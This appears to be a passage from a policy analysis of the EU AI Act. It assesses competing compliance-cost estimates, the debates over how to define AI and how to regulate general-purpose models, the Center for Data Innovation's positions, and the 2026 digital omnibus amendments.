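A month after Mueller's report, Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examined the costs for individual organisations, both providers and deployers, and left the effect on the wider economy for later. The individual organisation is the right level at which to judge the €400,000 figure, but most of the paper explains and criticises the Commission's analysis, and it covers the Center more briefly.

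They stressed that the impact assessment and the support study are separate sources, because the Commission had not adopted all of the study's figures. They wrote that the Center had apparently missed this, among other things, and asked the Commission to explain several topics more fully.

Mueller did confuse the two documents. CEPS found that the page numbers he cited do not exist in the impact assessment. He repeated the mistake when he defended himself to Tech Monitor, saying that the QMS figures came from the Commission's assessment. The confusion made the €400,000 look like an official figure, although the Commission had deliberately left QMS costs out. In their December paper, Barczentewicz and Mueller cited the support study by its correct title but kept the number.

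Haataja and Bryson, who called the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist", wrote in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022) that overall they applauded the law. In the same article, they argued that small firms would benefit more from technological compliance tools than from advice by national authorities. That may well be true, but it also suits Haataja's business. She is chief executive of Saidot, a Finnish AI governance company that stands to gain if more companies need help with compliance.

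But they also criticized the proposal. They considered its demand for unbiased data completely implausible, thought regulatory sandboxes would do little for most small firms, and wanted the Commission to clarify how the duties would change for a start-up whose product suddenly reached millions of people. Their interests also have little bearing on the charge of mixing up the sources, because anyone can check it against the two documents.

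### Later estimates

In *The AI Act*, a 2022 study from the consultancy Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues modelled a provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, more than twice the revenue in Mueller's example. Their estimates range from €229,444 to almost €4 million. The highest applies the support study's cost per system to the company's entire revenue, as if it spent all of it on developing AI. Applying that cost only to the research and development budget gives €611,000.

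The version they considered more realistic comes to €301,200 a year, made up of €146,400 for software subscriptions, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for conformity assessment. The total is 1.3 percent of revenue, or about 13 percent of profits at Mueller's margin. The lowest estimate assumes that publicly funded innovation hubs would take over some of the work.

Pellegrino and colleagues' €301,200 is a yearly total that leaves out one-off set-up costs, which make up most of Mueller's €400,000, so the two figures measure different things. They also treated the €71,400 for QMS upkeep as a software fee, although in the support study it is mostly a salary. The €138,000 is 4 percent of the research budget, the middle of a range of 2 to 6 percent. The total would be about €232,000 at 2 percent and about €370,000 at 6 percent.

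In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE gave higher figures, saying that a 50-person company making AI tools for machinery or medical devices would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially and then up to €150,000 a year. She cited the support study for the €320,000, but that is almost exactly the study's highest cost for a company of that size, and it applies to one without a quality management system. Manufacturers in these industries usually have such a system, and the corresponding range for them is €159,000 to €202,000.

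She cited a 2025 study by the German AI Association for the €600,000. Her footnote lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, but at least half of that is a yearly expense, not an initial one.

DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €3.3 billion a year covers the whole economy, so it cannot show what one small company would pay. It is also much smaller than the €60.2 billion a year that the association attributes to cybersecurity rules. The loss of up to 40 percent of profits in her article matches a figure in Mueller's press release, as do the €31 billion and 20 percent that the article gives without credit. The press release is therefore the likely source of all three.

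All these figures are projections or rest partly on them. Measured costs are scarce because the main high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when Bonefeld-Dahl wrote, and companies had no final standard to work from. Renda and colleagues had assumed that a QMS would follow ISO 9001, the general international standard, and expected an AI-specific one later. CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the European standard written for the Act, was still a draft that October.

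Bonefeld-Dahl did describe one actual case, in which a manufacturer abandoned an AI camera it had developed after assessing the Act's requirements. The camera was meant to stop animals from triggering the manufacturer's safety barriers at night and shutting down production. This is a single anonymous case from an association campaigning to change the law, but estimates of compliance costs leave out this kind of loss.

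### Relief for small firms in the final Act

Legislators kept the QMS requirement but softened it. Article 17 of the final Act lets providers adapt the system to the size of their organisation. Article 63 lets microenterprises (fewer than ten employees) meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Notified bodies must take these firms' size into account when setting fees.

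The Act also sets lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. Mueller's example company would therefore face a fine of at most €300,000, less than his estimate of its compliance costs, although authorities could also take its product off the market.

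A company with €10 million in turnover is too large for the simplified quality management system (QMS) in the 2024 text. The Commission's digital omnibus proposal would open that option to all small and medium-sized firms and extend some of the other concessions to slightly larger ones. How much this would save depends on how simple a QMS can be. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting one up was unavoidable, however small the company. If regulators accept a much simpler QMS from a company with ten employees, the estimate of €177,000 to €252,000 is too high.

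## Objections to the definition of AI and to rules for general-purpose models

The Act imposes compliance costs only on products that count as AI, so its definition of AI matters as much as its list of high-risk uses. Under the 2021 proposal, software was an AI system if its developers had used a technique from an annexed list and it generated outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation.

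In their December 2021 paper, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that this definition covered most software. In their view, the second condition excluded almost nothing, because nearly all software produces output for some human purpose, and the first was hardly stricter, because all software follows some kind of logic.

### Ordinary software under the 2021 draft

Their simplest example is a school that uses an Excel macro, a few lines of code in a spreadsheet, to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro looks up each child's postcode in one column and compares the result with another. This is a logical rule, so the macro uses a technique on the list. Its output also helps decide who gets a place, which was a listed high-risk use. The school would therefore need a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, a quality management system and a conformity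 assessment.

This is a fair reading of the draft. The rule on training data would have had little effect here, because the macro does not learn from data, but most of the other duties would have applied. An error in the spreadsheet could still keep a child from getting a place, though anyone who opened the file could find the error.

Their second example, a recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a licence legally required for the job, also fits the draft. The other three are weaker. A bank's tool for finding a caller's case files does not decide who gets credit, and a government chatbot that points citizens to the right service does not decide who receives it. The last is a city system that sets road charges and adjusts traffic lights. By the paper's own summary, infrastructure systems were high-risk only if they could endanger life or health, which is plausible for the lights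 but not for the charges. In these cases Barczentewicz and Mueller came close to treating whole sectors as high-risk, as Mueller had done in his cost estimate.

They offered legislators two narrower definitions. One would cover only "black-box" machine learning, whose outputs people cannot understand or trace. They acknowledged that this would penalise systems that are accurate and reliable but hard to explain. The other would define AI by its capabilities, for example as a system that makes autonomous decisions affecting "the physical welfare of its users". That wording would cover a self-driving car but not software that ranks job applicants, because the applicants are not its users and their physical welfare is not at stake. Yet the paper gives judging a job application as an example of what the law should cover.

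Barczentewicz and Mueller also criticised the proposed ban on "subliminal techniques", a term that EU law did not define. They suggested that all advertising tries to change behaviour. But the clause they quoted applied only where the technique caused physical or psychological harm, which most advertising does not cause. The final Act keeps the word "subliminal" and requires the harm to be significant.

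### Technology neutrality

Grady took up the black-box option in an early 2023 report, *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*. He defined technology neutrality as the principle that laws should not favour or penalise one set of technologies over another. He accepted that legislators could write special rules for AI where it posed new risks, but he thought only uninterpretable machine learning did so. The draft also covered software that had been in use for 30 years.

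The Commission had also appealed to neutrality in defending its broad definition. It wanted the law to treat all techniques for building AI alike, so that the law would cover new ones, whereas Grady wanted it to be neutral between AI and other ways of doing the same job.

A neural network and a points table written by a personnel manager can both rank job applicants, and both can mark down people with career gaps, many of whom are women. The 2021 draft would arguably have covered both programs, but Grady's definition would cover only the neural network. His best defence is that an employer can read the points table and correct it. But the rejected applicant can read neither program and loses the job either way. Haataja and Bryson's view that the law should define AI by its uses fits this example better because it starts from what the software does to people.

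In *‘Regulation by Outrage’ Is a Detriment to Emerging Technologies*, a podcast ITIF released in September 2023, Grady said that many scandals over automated decisions on welfare benefits involved a simple spreadsheet in which people had chosen all the weights. He worried that a law aimed at the technology would let those people escape accountability. But his examples also show that software can do serious harm without machine learning, which is a reason not to limit the law to black boxes.

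His proposed wording also had problems. Tavenner writes in the Center's press release, *AI Act Should Be Tech-Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation, New Report Argues*, that the definition would cover machine learning systems "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". The developer of a neural network knows its parameters, which are numbers stored in a file, but often cannot explain why they produce a particular result. A customer who buys a simple regression model may never see its parameters, so the definition could cover the kind of basic software that Grady wanted to exclude.

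### The final definition

Member states had begun to narrow the definition before Grady's report. Their joint position of December 2022 excluded programming a system with step-by-step instructions from machine learning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) explained. It also defined knowledge-based systems more narrowly, as typically combining a store of expert knowledge with a program that reasons from it. Grady's wording largely follows this text, but removes the knowledge-based systems and adds the clause about unknown parameters. In May 2023 the European Parliament's lead committees aligned their definition with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *AI Act* (2023), the technology industry association CCIA welcomed that change.

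Article 3 of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The article has no list of techniques. The preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The school's macro and the personnel manager's points table therefore no longer count as AI, but the neural network does. So do many machine learning systems whose reasoning people can follow and expert systems that draw inferences from stored knowledge, both of which Grady would have excluded. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing and some simple statistical predictions, which addresses part of his complaint about spreadsheets and linear regression. Legislators accepted the Center's criticism that the draft covered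 ordinary software, but they did not adopt the Center's remedy. Member states and other industry groups also wanted a narrower definition, so it is hard to say how much the Center contributed.

### General-purpose models and intended use

General-purpose models were plainly AI, but the 2021 proposal assigned duties according to a system's intended use, and these models had no single intended use. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* explains that, as a result, a system designed without a specific use would automatically not count as high-risk.

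Under the draft, a small company that built software for ranking job applicants on top of a large language model would be the provider of a high-risk system and would be responsible for training data it had never seen. The developer that chose the data would have few or no duties. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to regulate general-purpose systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

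A French proposal in 2022 would have extended the Act to the general-purpose systems themselves. The Center for Data Innovation (2022) held an online discussion of the proposal that September. According to its announcement, supporters thought this was the only way to keep the risk low in later high-risk applications, while opponents thought it would cover many systems that nobody intended for such uses. Two weeks later, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), ten industry associations urged legislators to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act and to preserve its risk-based approach.

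The Center's announcement did not take a position, but Grady's articles the following year shared the associations' main premise, that risk comes from how people use a system. Many risks do. A model does less damage when it writes a bad poem than when it wrongly rejects a job applicant. But some faults are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it, and a company that uses it for hiring may be unable to find or fix them.

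Researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and other organisations argued in an April 2023 policy brief, signed by 57 other people and institutions, that the Act should cover developers. They wanted rules for the whole life cycle of a general-purpose system and no exemption for its original developer. They were particularly concerned about systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that other companies build into their own products.

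### The ChatGPT amendment

In February 2023 the Center for Data Innovation published Grady's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage*. He wrote that the European Parliament was considering putting chatbots in the high-risk category regardless of their use. He listed five harmless products that would fall into it:

- Grammarly, which corrects text
- Prose Media, which produces marketing content
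- Speechmate, which writes speeches
- GitHub Copilot, which generates computer code
- Bloomberg's Brief Analyzer, which summarises documents for litigators

Grady said that material invented by a program was a problem in a scientific journal but not in a novel. To address misinformation, he preferred to rely on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that already places duties on online platforms and search engines.

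Aleksandr Tiulkanov found the text of the two likely amendments and replied in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. He pointed out that both covered only systems intended to generate complex text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". One, by Dragoş Tudorache and colleagues, exempted systems used only for content that a human reviews and for which a publisher in the EU takes legal responsibility. The other, by Brando Benifei and colleagues, exempted content that was evidently artistic or fictional. Tiulkanov concluded that ChatGPT was obviously outside both, because its users know they are talking to a machine and decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

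Tiulkanov was right that Grady had left out the most important conditions. GitHub Copilot writes code rather than articles or scripts, and Grammarly mostly corrects what a person has already written. Benifei's exemption also covered Grady's novel. But he was too confident about ChatGPT. The amendments referred to "a person", who could be a reader as well as the user, and readers often cannot tell that a machine wrote an article. Tudorache's exemption required that a system be used exclusively for reviewed content, and a chatbot open to everyone would not meet that condition. Much would have depended on how regulators interpreted the developer's intention.

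Tiulkanov objected to the amendments because they would have created a ninth high-risk area called "other applications". He feared that the Commission could then add almost any use to the list without going back to Parliament.

On the podcast, Grady repeated his claim without mentioning the conditions, saying that the amendment would treat writing a birthday card as no less risky than answering an asylum application. He also said the amendment would probably fail, and it did. The law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) reports that Parliament's June text did not make generative AI high-risk by default. Instead, Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models, such as registering them in an EU database and, for generative models, publishing summaries of the training data.

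### The 2023 deal and open-source models

The Center does not seem to have issued a statement on Parliament's text. In *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*, a July 2023 comment on American companies' voluntary commitments, it urged the US government to persuade the EU to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the AI Act.

When negotiators reached a deal in December, Castro called the law premature in a statement for ITIF (2023). He argued that legislators should have paused until they understood AI better, because bad laws are usually harder to fix than bad technology. Fortune (2023) quoted him and named Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple as ITIF's funders. Several of these companies develop models that the new rules cover. Castro's argument is reasonable as a general warning, although the EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force.

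The Center also seems to have made no statement on Parliament's final vote in March 2024. Barczentewicz, by then writing for another think tank, ICLE (2024), was less certain than he had been in 2021. He found it hard to say whether the Act would have much effect in either direction, because so much depended on rules regulators had yet to write.

That month, *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (Castro 2024) gave the Center's fullest account of the final rules on general-purpose models. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, do not have to prepare the technical documentation the Act requires of others, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. Castro called the threshold arbitrary because it did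 not correspond to any known risk.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough sign of what it can do, and it becomes rougher as training methods improve. The Act partly allows for this by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous and letting the Commission designate models below it. Castro's stronger point concerned projects that many unpaid volunteers run without a company behind them. They may have nobody to write a copyright policy or a summary of the training data, which the Act requires even for open-source models. But few such projects could afford to train a model above the threshold, so the heaviest duties are unlikely to apply to them.

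### The rules for general-purpose models

Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Unless the open-source exemption applies, it must also keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need. This partly solves the problem of the hiring company, which can now learn about the model's capabilities and limits but keeps its own duties as the provider of a high-risk system. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

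A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024) made six recommendations for the code. By then the Center was trying to shape the rules rather than stop them. It wanted developers to disclose more to companies building on their models than to the public, which it thought would gain little from disclosures about training data. It also asked regulators to take account of existing law, follow international work on risk, start with what developers could already do, and make innovation and adoption the code's main purpose.

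The most contentious recommendation was to separate "actual" from "speculative" risks and focus developers' duties on the actual ones. This resembles the Center's 2020 demand for clear evidence of consumer harm. The change would spare developers from testing for dangers that may never appear. It would also weaken the rules where they differ most from ordinary product law, because the duties for systemic risk are meant to catch dangerous abilities before anyone uses them to do harm.

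Thirteen independent experts wrote the final code with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Center does not appear to have published a response. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but enforcement began a year later for new models and begins in August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

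The Future Society, a non-profit that had argued for regulating these models, estimated in December 2023 that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for a €100 million model. Mueller's much higher estimate of 17 percent was for a small system with high-risk duties, whereas The Future Society's was for large models, whose developers can spread the cost of paperwork and testing over a much bigger budget. Neither estimate includes the cost to a company of delaying a product or withholding it from Europe because of the rules.

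The rules for models single out one kind of technology, and Grady argued for neutrality because he thought laws that do this age badly. But the 2021 draft, which had no such rules, also aged badly. It was based only on intended use, and within two years it failed to cover an important part of the industry. The computing threshold in the model rules, however, will need regular revision.

### Adoption and the digital omnibus

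After the Act became law, the Center turned to whether European companies were using AI. In *EU Competitiveness Hinges on Digital Adoption Not Digital Regulation*, Bhatti (2024) blamed the EU's digital laws for delays that three technology companies had announced in three months. But Meta had decided on its delay because of an investigation in June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. In April 2025, *EU's AI Ambitions Take a Step Forward, but Regulatory Reform Must Follow* (Bhatti, 2025) welcomed plans to simplify the Act and called for the GDPR to be simplified too.

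Castro made the strongest version of the claim on 8 October 2025, in a statement that ITIF's Center published from London in response to the Commission's strategy for AI adoption. Citing no data, he said that Europe lagged because of its "stifling regulatory climate", starting with the AI Act, and not for lack of talent or ambition, and that businesses were staying away from AI for fear of regulators.

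In June, the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its “Apply AI Strategy”* (2025) had offered some evidence, citing news reports that Google had held back an AI feature in most EU countries and that Meta had excluded the EU from its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. These cases suggest that European rules can delay products, but they do not show that the AI Act was the cause, or that businesses with plenty of other AI tools to choose from adopted less AI as a result. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply when the reports appeared, although companies may have been preparing for them.

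The same comments undercut Castro's explanation. They list limited technical expertise, outdated infrastructure, tight budgets and uncertainty about AI's effects as barriers for public bodies, and say that private companies face many of them too. They also call access to good data one of the main barriers that firms report. Regulation may well belong on this list, especially since many start-ups were unsure whether the high-risk rules covered them. But the Center did not try to separate the effect of regulation from that of the other barriers, so it did not show that regulation was the main reason for slow adoption.

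When the Commission proposed the digital omnibus that November, Bhatti (2025) welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, the changes to cookie banners and better access to data. But she wrote in *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes* that delays and narrow exemptions would "simply kick the can down the road". She objected that the EU still put precaution before progress and left the heaviest burdens on large companies. Her criticism went further than the June comments, which had called for simpler compliance within the existing law.

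The AI part of the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it postponed the high-risk rules and the duty to watermark AI-generated content. It also gave companies more room to process sensitive personal data when they need it to detect and correct bias. It kept the Act's risk-based structure, which Bhatti had wanted the EU to reconsider. The Center does not seem to have commented on the final version.
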